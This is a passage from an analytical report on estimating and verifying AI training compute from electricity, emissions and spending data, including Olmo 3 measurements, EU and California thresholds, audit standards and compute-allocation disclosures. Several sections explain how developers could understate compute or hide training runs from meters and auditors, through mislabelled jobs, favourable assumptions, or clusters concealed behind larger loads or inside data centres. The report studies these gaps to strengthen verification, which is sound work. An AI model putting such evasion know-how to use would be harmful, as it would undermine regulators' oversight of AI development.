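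The guidelines use the cumulative total to decide whether a model poses systemic risk. If it doesn't, they define its training compute as only the operations "directly contributing to parameter updates", which would leave out synthetic data generation. A regulator checking the technical documentation of a model just under the 10^25 threshold could therefore find a figure that is lawful but well below the cumulative total used to classify the model.

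**Teacher models.** In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Neither document counts the teacher's own training, although it may have used most of the electricity. Erben and colleagues count the operations the teacher performs to produce outputs for the student. The Commission exempts only the teacher's training, so its general rule presumably covers those operations too. Likewise, training a reward model, which scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, doesn't count, but running it probably does.

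**Reinforcement-learning rollouts.** A rollout is one of the model's attempts at a task. Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, to explain why rollouts should count. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the training operations would have missed more than 99% of the total. The guidelines don't cover rollouts by name, but rollouts are private data that a model generates for its own training, so the rule on synthetic data seems to apply.

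Everyone counts fine-tuning, though it has often used little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one supervised fine-tuning stage for Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, training after pretraining took about 20% of the total. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute. The Commission has no such cut-off, although its 30% allowance for error has a similar effect.

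**Serving customers.** Answering customers' requests isn't training, so it doesn't count even when it happens on the same chips. But if a developer later trains a new model on those answers, the answers closely resemble private synthetic data, and the guidelines don't settle whether the operations that produced them would then count.

### How the electricity for Olmo 3 was divided

The best public measurements come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that develops the Olmo models. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) tracked the development of Olmo 3, which has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes as an "Instruct" model, which follows instructions, and a "Think" model, which reasons at length before answering.

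The researchers recorded the power of each H100 more than once a second. They multiplied it by 1.74 to allow for other computing equipment and by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2. The accelerators' share of the total is therefore based mainly on measurements, and the remainder on standard factors. Synthetic data was generated on a different machine, the Frontier supercomputer, for which the researchers assumed an average of 400 watts per AMD processor, or 200 for each of its two computing chips.

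Development and training used about 12.3 GWh in total. The study gives emissions for development and synthetic data, which can be converted to electricity by dividing by its factor of 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

| Use | Electricity (GWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining | 1.73 | 14% |
| All later stages of the final runs | 0.22 | 2% |
| Development, including experiments and failed runs | 8.30 | 68% |
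| Synthetic data generation | 2.03 | 17% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) A regulator that metered the H100s and attributed all their electricity to the final models would overestimate the final runs' consumption about fivefold. The final runs also cover both model sizes and all four released versions. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took 1.42 GWh, less than 12% of the project's total.

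Generating the synthetic data used slightly more electricity than all the final runs together. Under the Commission's rules, this generation would count only if the developer kept the data private. A meter at the Texas site that housed the H100s would not have recorded any of that electricity.

Merging also affects which runs count. The team fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model twice, at different learning rates, and merged the results, so both runs would count. Each used about 12,400 kilowatt-hours. If the team had kept only the better one, the other would have been a discarded experiment, even though it used the same amount of electricity.

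Energy use can be a poor guide to the number of operations, even within a single project. During reinforcement learning for the larger Think model, generating rollouts used 85,817 kilowatt-hours and updating the parameters used 12,148. The accelerators doing the updates spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for rollouts.

The updates processed about 18.7 billion tokens. If the model generated only those tokens, at two operations per parameter, the rollouts took about 1.2 × 10^21 operations. The updates, at six per parameter, took 3.6 × 10^21. The rollouts would have used seven times as much electricity as the updates for a third of the operations. They would have performed nearly 60 times fewer operations per kilowatt-hour than pretraining. The gap is smaller if the model generated many rollouts that the team didn't use, but a regulator that applied the pretraining rate to this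 electricity would still greatly overestimate the compute.

Development took 82% of the project's H100-hours, up from about 50% in the same group's earlier study of models that had mostly gone through pretraining. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages, since each needs its own experiments. Development accounted for 68.5% of accelerator-hours in pretraining and more than 91% in every later stage.

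These models are still small. By the parameter formula, pretraining the larger one on 6 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a ninth of the European threshold.

### How frontier companies divide their compute

Financial records suggest that larger companies have a similar split. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

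If electricity use were proportional to spending, a regulator that attributed all of a company's research computing to its final runs would overestimate those runs' electricity use by a factor of four to ten. Operations are probably split more evenly between experiments and final runs, because experiments keep chips less busy. The estimates also have wide error margins.

But a regulator couldn't use these shares to test a declaration. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu mostly started from estimates of each model's training compute and converted them into dollars using an assumed utilisation and price. If a developer had understated the parameters or tokens behind those estimates, its final runs would just look like a smaller share of its spending.

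Evidence on serving is more limited. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of projected total expenses of $9.7 billion. Because that total includes staff and other costs as well as compute, training must have accounted for at least 42% of the company's compute spending that year.

Serving's share has probably grown since then. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same period of 2026, while its revenue grew thirteenfold, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Most of that revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use. But the spending figure combines serving with other uses, so it doesn't show how much went to training, let alone to one model.

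### One meter reading and four lawful declarations

Suppose the hypothetical developer has grown, and its site now uses 40 GWh in a year. Pretraining a large model took 7 GWh, later training 1 GWh, and generating synthetic data 3 GWh. An experimental branch of the model took 4 GWh, other experiments 10 GWh, and serving customers 15 GWh. For simplicity, assume all the work ran on H100s with the same efficiency as before, about 1.05 × 10^24 operations per GWh.

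The meter reading is accurate and the developer is honest. Its declaration still depends on what it did with the results.

| What the developer did | Electricity that counts (GWh) | Declared compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released the large model and published the synthetic data | 8 | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Released the large model and kept the data private | 11 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
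| Kept the data private and merged in the experimental branch | 15 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Kept the large model as a teacher and released only a small student | 1 | 1.0 × 10^24 | No |

In the last case, the 1 GWh of later training was used to train the student, including generating the teacher's outputs for it, and the synthetic data was used to train the teacher. The highest declaration is 15 times the lowest, although the electricity use is exactly the same.

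A regulator that converted the whole 40 GWh into operations would get an upper limit of 4.2 × 10^25, which is consistent with all four declarations. Subtracting the electricity for customers would lower the limit to 2.6 × 10^25, which is still too high to show whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The Commission also allows a 30% margin of error. In the second case, where the exact total is 1.15 × 10^25, a provider whose best estimate was 9.0 × 10^24 would be within that margin and below the threshold.

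### Whether dedicated clusters or job logs would settle it

Developers could keep training separate from other work. If a cluster of accelerators were used only for one declared run, a meter on that cluster would record the run's electricity directly. This is most realistic for pretraining, which already needs many thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months. Pretraining used 89% of the electricity for Olmo 3's final runs, so in a similar project a dedicated meter could capture most of the final runs' electricity.

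The meter would capture less of the compute behind a model that relies heavily on synthetic data or reinforcement learning, since a developer can spread that work over other machines. It would also include crashes, tests and repeated calculations, which don't count toward the declared total.

Dedicated clusters would be expensive for companies that move workloads between chips and cloud providers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns its workloads to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud companies. According to its share-offering prospectus, this took years of investment and helps keep costs down. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so leaving even 1% of its capacity idle to keep workloads separate could waste nearly $100 million a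 quarter.

Job logs are a cheaper way to identify which operations belong to the declared run. The software that assigns work to a cluster can record which accelerators each job used and when, and the developer can match those times with power readings. Morrison and colleagues argue that their own breakdown disproves the claim that such accounting is impractical. This is a good point, but a company with many models and several cloud suppliers would have far more records to reconcile.

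The logs would need more than times and kilowatt-hours, because whether a job counts can depend on what happens months later. A developer would have to keep:

- the accelerators, running time and electricity of every job, including failed ones and those on rented machines;
- the checkpoint each job started from, the checkpoints it produced, and any later merging;
- the model that generated each synthetic dataset, the number of samples it produced, including rejects, and whether the data is public;
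- the time that shared accelerators spent on training, rollouts and customers' requests.

This goes well beyond the documentation Erben and colleagues recommend, which covers the hardware for each training phase, utilisation, training time, the model's design and the estimation method. The guidelines call for providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, but don't require job logs.

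With complete logs, a regulator could add up the electricity used by all the jobs and compare the total with the building's meter. A gap would suggest missing jobs, but the comparison would not reveal a falsely labeled one. If the developer in the example recorded its merged branch as an abandoned experiment, its declaration would fall from 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the logs would still add up to 40 GWh. To test the label, the regulator would need to examine the checkpoints, which developers guard far more closely than their electricity bills.

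## How large a misstatement the whole calculation could reveal

The backward calculation is a chain of multiplications and divisions, so its total error depends on how the errors in its five links combine. A regulator also has to separate the training run's electricity from the other electricity used at the same company or site. At a large company this is usually the harder problem, because even perfect conversion factors don't show which electricity went into the run.

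### How the errors combine

Suppose the true value of a term lies within a factor F of the estimate, anywhere from the estimate divided by F to the estimate multiplied by F. When several such terms multiply together and their errors are unrelated, the squares of their natural logarithms add:

(ln F)² = (ln F₁)² + (ln F₂)² + (ln F₃)² + …

Two terms that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 therefore give a combined uncertainty of a factor of about 2.7. The worst case is a factor of 4, which requires both errors to be at their largest and in the same direction. Squaring the errors also gives most of the weight to the largest one.

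The table compares a regulator that has only public annual figures with one that has meters on the run's own server racks and knows the hardware. Each factor is the square root of the ratio of the highest plausible value to the lowest, and both columns take the accelerators' average power as given.

| Link | Public annual figures, unknown hardware | Factor | Metered run, known hardware | Factor |
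|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions to electricity | 0.35–0.45 kg per kWh | 1.13 | Read from the meter | 1.00 |
| Company to training run | 9.6–22.6% of the electricity | 1.53 | Meter covers only the run | 1.00 |
| Building to processor | Unknown type of site | 1.48 | Rack meters, known server | 1.08 |
| Processor to operations | Most current chips, 16-bit or 8-bit, 20–60% utilisation | 3.32 | H100s, 16-bit, 30–50% utilisation | 1.29 |
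| Operations to legal total | Synthetic data may add up to 25% | 1.12 | Job logs show what counts | 1.00 |
| Combined | | 3.8 | | 1.3 |

These totals are illustrative. The ranges show how far published values differ, and nobody has tested them on a large set of real training runs.

An energy estimate based on the annual figures would not clearly contradict a developer's declaration of 9.5 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 3 × 10^25. An estimate based on the metered run would conflict with the same declaration once the true figure passed about 1.2 × 10^25. The European Commission also allows an error of 30% in the declaration itself. Including that error raises the ratio of true to declared operations at which the metered estimate would show a conflict from 1.3 to about 1.45, and barely changes the ratio for the annual figures.

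About 80% of the squared error in the annual case comes from not knowing the hardware, its precision and its utilisation. Removing every other uncertainty would reduce the combined factor only from 3.8 to 3.3. Learning that the chips were H100s using 16-bit numbers would instead reduce it to 2.3, without installing any new meters. A regulator should therefore probably ask about chips and precision before asking for a better emission factor.

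Public annual figures are unlikely to reveal a misstatement much smaller than a factor of four. The range for the run's share of the electricity comes from Denain and Wu's estimates of how much research computing goes into final training runs. That range fits a developer that serves few customers and trains one main model a year. At Google, one run's share could be close to zero. At a company with sites on both a coal-heavy grid and a hydropower grid, the first link alone could be wrong by more than a factor of four.

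### Errors that move together

The formula assumes that errors in its terms are independent, but several terms in the backward calculation are linked.

Some linked errors cancel. If the assumed power per accelerator is too high and the server multiplier is too low by the same factor, the estimate of accelerator-hours doesn't change, because it depends only on the product of the two. Treating the two uncertainties as independent would then overstate the total error.

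The link between power and efficiency is harder to deal with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers estimating a data centre's total operations by multiplying the chips' power draw by their energy efficiency. It suggests working out the efficiency from reference measurements and the power draw at the time, temperature, cooling, hours of use and hardware wear. A misread power draw would then affect the calculation twice, through both the energy and the efficiency.

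Other errors bias every estimate in the same direction. For example, using servers' rated power makes the estimate of accelerator-hours too low for every run. Averaging over many runs would not reduce this kind of error, but a regulator that knew about it could correct for it.

The assumption fails when the misstatement is deliberate. A developer that wants to mislead a regulator can choose every doubtful input in its own favour, so the factors multiply. Their product in the table is nearly 10 for the annual figures and 1.4 for the metered run. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance, so their tolerance is less lax than it first appears for a regulator that has only public data.

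### One run beside a year's electricity

A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. At 1.3 kilowatts per accelerator, including the rest of the server and cooling, the run uses about 9 GWh, which is nearly what a steady 1-megawatt load uses in a year. A site that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8,760 GWh, so the run is about 0.1% of its total.

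The power figure is reasonable but depends on the site. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts an H100 server's actual draw at about 1 kilowatt per accelerator and adds 30% to 110% for cooling. The low end gives the 1.3 kilowatts used here. Parshall uses 60%, which would raise the run's electricity to about 11 GWh, but that figure is meant for small hidden clusters with ordinary air conditioning.

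Newer chips use less energy for the same amount of computation. The GB200 figures below assume 1,200 watts per accelerator, a multiplier of 1.74 for other computing equipment and a PUE of 1.08, also at 40% utilisation.

| Chips and precision | 10^25 operations (GWh) | Share of a 1 GW site's year | 10^26 operations (GWh) | Share of a 1 GW site's year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.1 | 0.10% | 91 | 1.0% |
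| GB200, 16-bit | 6.3 | 0.07% | 63 | 0.7% |
| GB200, 8-bit | 3.1 | 0.04% | 31 | 0.4% |

If developers could train entirely with 4-bit numbers on GB300s at the same utilisation, 10^25 operations would take only about 1.2 GWh. The real figure would probably be higher, because lower precision tends to reduce utilisation. Even so, a fixed legal threshold corresponds to less electricity with each generation of chips, while the sites get larger.

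At a 1 GW site, a 10^25 FLOP training run can use less energy than the electricity meter's error. According to Parshall, the best billing meters between regional grids are accurate to about 0.1%, and 0.2% and 0.5% are also common. An error of 0.5% over a year at this site would be 44 GWh, enough for almost five such runs on H100s. Meters can be much more accurate than their ratings. Parshall found that two meters rated at 0.5% on the California Institute of Technology campus agreed to within about 0.02% of the load.

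Better meters would not remove the normal variation in the site's energy use. If a slightly warmer year raised its PUE from 1.10 to 1.11, cooling the same computers would take another 80 GWh. To detect an unexplained 9 GWh in the annual total, a regulator would have to predict cooling, the number of idle servers and customers' demand far more precisely than any of the studies of data-centre power predicted them.

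Parshall studied whether a country's electricity grid could reveal clusters of 16 H100s hidden outside data centres. That is roughly the largest cluster that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households, whereas most businesses use far less electricity at night. Of 796 buildings with measured loads averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load as steady as a cluster's. A hidden cluster with its own meter should therefore stand out, although one run of 10^25 operations in a year would need about 50 such clusters.

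A developer could hide a cluster behind the meter of a larger customer. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much electricity as the cluster, since a larger increase would be noticeable. By this test, only about fifty American industrial sites could hide 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts, the number Parshall calculates for a run of 10^27 operations over two years. (That calculation implies a utilisation of about 80%. At 40%, the run would need twice as many chips and twice the power.)

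Parshall leaves data centres out of this count because treaty inspectors would examine them separately. Without inspectors, data centres would be ideal places to hide computing. If the same one-fifth rule applied to a 1 GW AI site, 200 MW could go unnoticed, enough for H100s to perform about 1.9 × 10^27 operations in a year.

### Why too little electricity proves more than too much

A company's electricity use limits how much computation it could have done. If it used only 1 GWh in a year on H100s, it could not have trained a model with 10^25 operations that year, whatever it declared. But high electricity use doesn't prove that it trained a large model. If it used 100 GWh and declared a small one, the rest of the electricity could have gone to experiments, serving customers or idle machines.

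A regulator rules out a large run by using the assumptions that would make the run as large as possible. It can show that a declaration is too low only if its estimate exceeds the declared figure even under the assumptions that would make the run as small as possible.

| Link | To rule out a large run | To expose an understated run |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions to electricity | Assume the lowest plausible emission factor | Assume the highest plausible emission factor |
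| Company to training run | Assume all the electricity went into the run, and include every site and rented machine | Show how much of the electricity could not have gone to anything else |
| Building to processor | Assume the lowest plausible overheads | Assume the highest plausible overheads |
| Processor to operations | Assume the most efficient chips, low precision and high utilisation | Assume the least efficient chips, high precision and low utilisation |
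| Operations to legal total | Add any operations that count but took place elsewhere | Show that the operations are of a kind that counts |

Both columns are manageable for emissions, buildings and processors. The uncertainty is sometimes large, but every quantity has a sensible minimum and maximum. For example, a server always uses some electricity for fans, and no chip can exceed its peak speed.

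The company's other work has no such limit. Unless the regulator knows what else the machines did, it can't rule out that the declared run used almost none of the electricity. The legal total has the same problem, because a discarded experiment can use as much electricity as a merged branch, but only the merged branch counts. These two links are enough to bring the lower bound close to zero, even with accurate meters.

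The ceiling can be useful for small companies. On Google's Ironwood, the most efficient 8-bit chip among those compared earlier, a run of 10^25 operations would need about 1.4 GWh, assuming 60% utilisation, a PUE of 1.08 and a server multiplier of 1.30. A developer that used less electricity than that across all its own and rented sites almost certainly stayed below the European threshold, at least if it didn't train with 4-bit numbers. A regulator could use this test to clear many universities and start-ups without asking for their training records, if it was confident it had found all the machines.

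The ceiling is much less useful for checking the companies that regulators worry about. Under both the AI Act and California's SB 53, a developer gains by declaring too little compute, since a lower figure can take a model below a threshold and so avoid duties. The energy check is best at catching overstatement, which developers have little reason to attempt.

One way around this is to ask an operator to explain all of a data centre's computing, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors confirm the declarations, partly by rerunning some of the work. The inspectors then compare the total verified work with what the chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, the chips could not also have done a large hidden run.

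This reverses the burden of proof, since unexplained electricity would count against the operator. But the accounts would have to be nearly complete. If an operator explained 98% of a year's electricity at a 1 GW site with H100s, the remaining 175 GWh would be enough for 19 training runs at the European threshold. The operator would have to explain about 99.9% to rule out even one run.

A declared total may also leave out the operations chips use to recalculate intermediate results. In an example from the same study, an operator declares a run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. At the same proportion, a declared run of 10^26 would leave an excess of 5 × 10^25. An inspector could mistake that excess for a hidden model well above the European threshold, or an operator who had trained such a model could attribute its operations to recalculation.

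Some of the missing information may become easier to get. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among the figures the company has decided to report, and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor those figures. Reliable shares for training, experiments and customers would considerably reduce the uncertainty in the weakest step of the calculation. But the shares would have to be very precise to test a single run, because one percentage point of a large company's compute can use more electricity than the run.

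### Working backward from Olmo 3's electricity

The Olmo 3 models allow a partial test of the method on real data. Morrison and colleagues measured the accelerators' power and logged the hours separately, so a reader can calculate the hours from the electricity and compare them with the log.

The estimates below assume a PUE of 1.08, a server multiplier of 1.82 and 700 watts per accelerator, as in the first worked example. Together these give 1.38 kilowatt-hours of site electricity per accelerator-hour. The base models include every stage of training that the Think and Instruct versions share.

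| Stage | Site electricity (kWh) | Estimated accelerator-hours | Logged accelerator-hours | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B base model | 1,514,671 | 1,101,000 | 1,120,912 | −2% |
| 7B base model | 315,366 | 229,000 | 246,513 | −7% |
| 32B Think, later training | 98,464 | 71,600 | 96,561 | −26% |
| 32B Instruct, later training | 5,659 | 4,100 | 7,128 | −42% |
| 7B Think, later training | 8,524 | 6,200 | 10,046 | −38% |
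| 7B Instruct, later training | 4,646 | 3,400 | 4,169 | −19% |
| All final runs | 1,947,330 | 1,415,000 | 1,485,329 | −5% |

The result for the larger base model is partly luck. Its accelerators averaged about 647 watts, so the assumed 700 was 8% too high. But the study's overheads come to 2.09 times the accelerators' electricity, compared with 1.97 in the estimate, and the two differences nearly cancel. Since the study's overheads are standard factors, a fairer test starts from the accelerators' measured electricity alone, about 725,000 kilowatt-hours. Dividing that by 0.7 kilowatts gives 1.04 million accelerator-hours, which is 8% too low but still quite good.

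The method is less accurate for later training, where chips spent more time waiting. The chips averaged only 380 watts during the 32B Instruct model's later training, so a regulator who assumed 700 watts would miss many of the chip-hours. This hardly affects the total because training the base models used 94% of the final runs' electricity. The error would be larger for a model that relied more on reinforcement learning.

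Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model used 1.42 GWh, which gives about 1.03 million accelerator-hours. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, that is 1.5 × 10^24 operations. The parameter formula gives 1.15 × 10^24 for a model of this size trained on 6 trillion tokens. The energy estimate is 28% too high, mainly because the chips' utilisation was nearer 31%. This error is just within the factor of 1.3 for a metered run with known hardware. If the regulator had assumed 8-bit training, its estimate would have been about two and a half times the formula's figure.

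The same calculation works much less well for reinforcement learning. For the 32B Think model, it gives 1.0 × 10^23 operations, roughly 20 times the number implied by the tokens used in the updates. Counting unused rollouts would reduce the gap, but probably not by enough to make the estimate useful.

If the regulator can't separate the final run from the rest of the project, an honest declaration can look like a serious understatement. Final runs and development together used about 10.3 GWh on the H100 cluster. Converting all of that energy to compute gives 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the European threshold and nine times the 1.2 × 10^24 that pretraining the larger model took.

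Starting from emissions instead of energy makes little further difference in this case. The same work produced an estimated 3,404 tonnes. A regulator that used the US average emission factor of about 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, instead of the local 0.332, would get 9.7 GWh and 1.0 × 10^25 operations. If it then assumed that final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the total, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, it would estimate that they used between 1.0 × 10^24 and 2.3 × 10^24 operations. That range includes the right answer, but the share used for final runs, the most important number in the calculation, would come from other companies.

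The test also had advantages that a regulator would rarely have. All the H100s were in one cluster that served no customers. The developer published its accelerator-hours and wanted outsiders to understand the figures.

### Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26

Energy accounts can do little to test a real declaration from a large company. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer published a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and reports its clarification that the operation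 count includes reinforcement learning.

Nobody could refute the statement with data on Anthropic's electricity use. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s would take about 91 GWh. If Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, as its rival OpenAI estimated, running it for a year would use about 12,300 GWh, enough for more than 130 such runs. Accurate meter readings from every site would be consistent with both the company's statement and a figure several times higher.

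Spending records would have the same problem. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, based on the third quarter of 2026. At $2.50 per H100-hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $175 million, which is less than half a per cent of that annual spending.

Anthropic has incentives in both directions. A total below 10^26 would keep a model under California's threshold. But the company also wants that threshold lowered, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, according to IT之家. He expects this because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data.

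The disclosure also provides a rare check on outside estimates. In backslashN's discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who has published estimates of the leading companies' training compute, explains an earlier guess that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. The revised guess is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 operations by the parameter formula, roughly a quarter of the original.

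The revision shows how errors in different estimates can be linked. Nesov infers a model's size partly from the price of running it, so lowering the size estimate also meant lowering the estimate of how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips. Nesov also now thinks the company trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit. Because 16-bit operations take about twice as much electricity, the original and revised estimates differ fourfold in operations but only about twofold in energy, equivalent to the work of about 50,000 and 25,000 H100s. A regulator who knew exactly how much electricity the run used might still have struggled to choose between the estimates without knowing the precision.

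The new guess is also unconfirmed. Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its models but no figure for any one of them. Nesov points out that, because the limit covers only "most" models, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did as well.

If developers need less compute for the same capabilities, they also use less electricity, which leaves a regulator less to detect. backslashN considers this very bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26 operations. That would draw 10 megawatts for a year on H100s, or less than 4 megawatts on GB200s using 8-bit numbers.

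## What auditors and independent meters could add

Much of the uncertainty in the backward calculation concerns facts that the developer knows and the regulator doesn't, such as which jobs ran on which chips. Auditors could inspect the developer's records of those facts, and meters outside the developer's control could provide a check on some of them. Carbon auditors already check electricity figures this way, though for a different purpose.

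### What a carbon auditor tests

Two international standards cover assurance of emissions. ISO 14064-3 applies only to greenhouse gas statements, while ISSA 5000 applies to all sustainability information. ISSA 5000 takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so auditors of calendar-year reporters will generally first need it for 2027. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which publishes ISSA 5000, is retiring its older greenhouse gas standard, according to The Accountant.

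Both standards offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to be highly confident, though not certain, and gives a positive opinion on the figure. For limited assurance, the auditor does fewer checks and reports only whether anything suggested a material misstatement. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), a national edition of the standard, describes the limited level as "substantially lower".

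A misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of the people who rely on the figure. Those people can set a numerical threshold, and if they don't, ISO 14064-3 requires the auditor to set one. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that omissions count as well as wrong numbers, so a company that left a data centre out of its account could have made a material misstatement.

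The Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Greenhouse gases* (2022), a draft national standard identical to ISO 14064-3, lists 13 techniques for gathering evidence. For purchased electricity, an auditor can trace the reported total back to meter readings and invoices, which tends to expose amounts that no records support. Working forward from the invoices to the total tends to expose omissions, so a regulator worried about understatement should care more about this second test. The auditor can also ask the electricity supplier to confirm the invoices, check when the meters were last calibrated, and redo the company's arithmetic.

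Suppose the hypothetical developer's invoices show 10 GWh for the year, but its emissions account includes only 9 GWh. An auditor who compared the two would find the missing 1 GWh, even without knowing that the developer had trained a model.

ISO 14064-3 normally requires a site visit on a first audit, unless the auditor can justify skipping it. During the visit, the auditor checks that the equipment on site matches the manufacturer's data in the company's calculations. If a company has estimated a large share of its emissions, perhaps because it has no meter in a shared building, the auditor must make its own estimate for comparison. The standard also advises auditors not to show the company their plan for gathering evidence, which makes it harder for the company to prepare only the records the auditors will ask for.

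### Why a clean opinion says little about one run

An auditor of company emissions tests whether the company followed the accounting rules, which don't require the company to report what the electricity was used for. In the earlier example of a 40 GWh site, the developer could lawfully declare anything from 1.0 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 operations, depending on what it did with the results, and the auditor would give the same clean opinion on its emissions in every case.

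Materiality thresholds also make audits less useful to a regulator interested in one run. With a 5% threshold, an auditor of the hypothetical developer would treat leaving out its 1 GWh run as material, because the run is 10% of the total. But at a site that draws 1 gigawatt all year, an auditor could treat omissions below 438 GWh as immaterial, enough for about 48 runs on H100s at the European compute threshold.

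A clean audit opinion is still useful for ruling out large training runs. Ruling them out requires a complete electricity total, and a regulator has good reason to trust that total if the auditor has traced the invoices and checked the list of sites. If the developer rents its computing, the auditor would also need records from the cloud company.

To test a declaration of training compute, a regulator would need a separate engagement, which would have to cover:

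- the accelerators the developer used, including rented ones, compared with purchase and rental records;
- the run's electricity, from meters on the server racks, and the calibration of those meters;
- the numerical precision and utilisation, tested on the machines themselves;
- the number of parameters and training tokens, compared with the saved model and the data records;
- the jobs that the law counts, including later merging and private synthetic data.

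The audit team would therefore need machine-learning engineers as well as carbon specialists. It would also need a different standard of materiality. An error of just over 5% would put the true figure above the European threshold if a developer declares 9.5 × 10^24 operations, but it would take a tenfold error if the developer declares 1.0 × 10^24. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so it would have to tell the auditor whether to check that the declared figure is that accurate or that it falls on the correct side of the threshold.

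The carbon standards don't fit this work well. A count of operations isn't a greenhouse gas statement, and it probably isn't sustainability information either. A more general standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised), looks like a better fit. IESBA, the international ethics board for accountants, says this standard will no longer apply to sustainability assurance in places that adopt ISSA 5000, but that doesn't rule out using it for other subjects.

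Auditors also need clear criteria to test a figure against, but the Commission's guidelines don't settle whether some operations count, such as those for reinforcement-learning rollouts. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different totals from the same logs.

ISO 14064-3 describes a way around this problem, called agreed-upon procedures. The auditor carries out specified checks and reports the results without giving an opinion, and the user decides what the results mean. A regulator could ask an auditor to count the accelerators, read the rack meters and add up the logged hours. The regulator would then apply the law to the results. This is probably the most practical place to start, because the auditor wouldn't have to settle questions the Commission has left open.

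### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing between different kinds of work. Their aim is to slow AI development by moving computing away from research that makes models more capable, and they want outsiders to be able to check that a company has really done so. They call the reports Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD). The process has four steps:

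1. The company logs every job, with its accelerator-hours, the type of accelerator, the dates, who ran it, and the model or data involved.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit, sorts the jobs into categories, and estimates how much capacity was idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, together with its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

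In their example, 64% of a company's computing goes to research on capabilities and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds into training, 7% is idle, and the rest goes to safeguards and other research. They suggest that a company first include these reports in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, and later move them to a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as its financial disclosures.

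The published shares would narrow the range for the run's share of the electricity, but they would not isolate a declared run, because capabilities research includes experiments and data generation as well as final training. The logs behind the shares would be much more useful because they would show which customer requests fed into training and which jobs an AI agent had started, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards. A regulator would still need to know which saved models the developer later merged or released.

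More frequent reports would also make a run easier to see. A site that draws 1 gigawatt uses 336 GWh in two weeks. If a run of 10^26 operations on H100s fell entirely within one two-week reporting period, its 91 GWh would be 27% of that period's total, compared with about 1% of a year's total. A run of 10^25 operations would be just under 3% of the two-week total.

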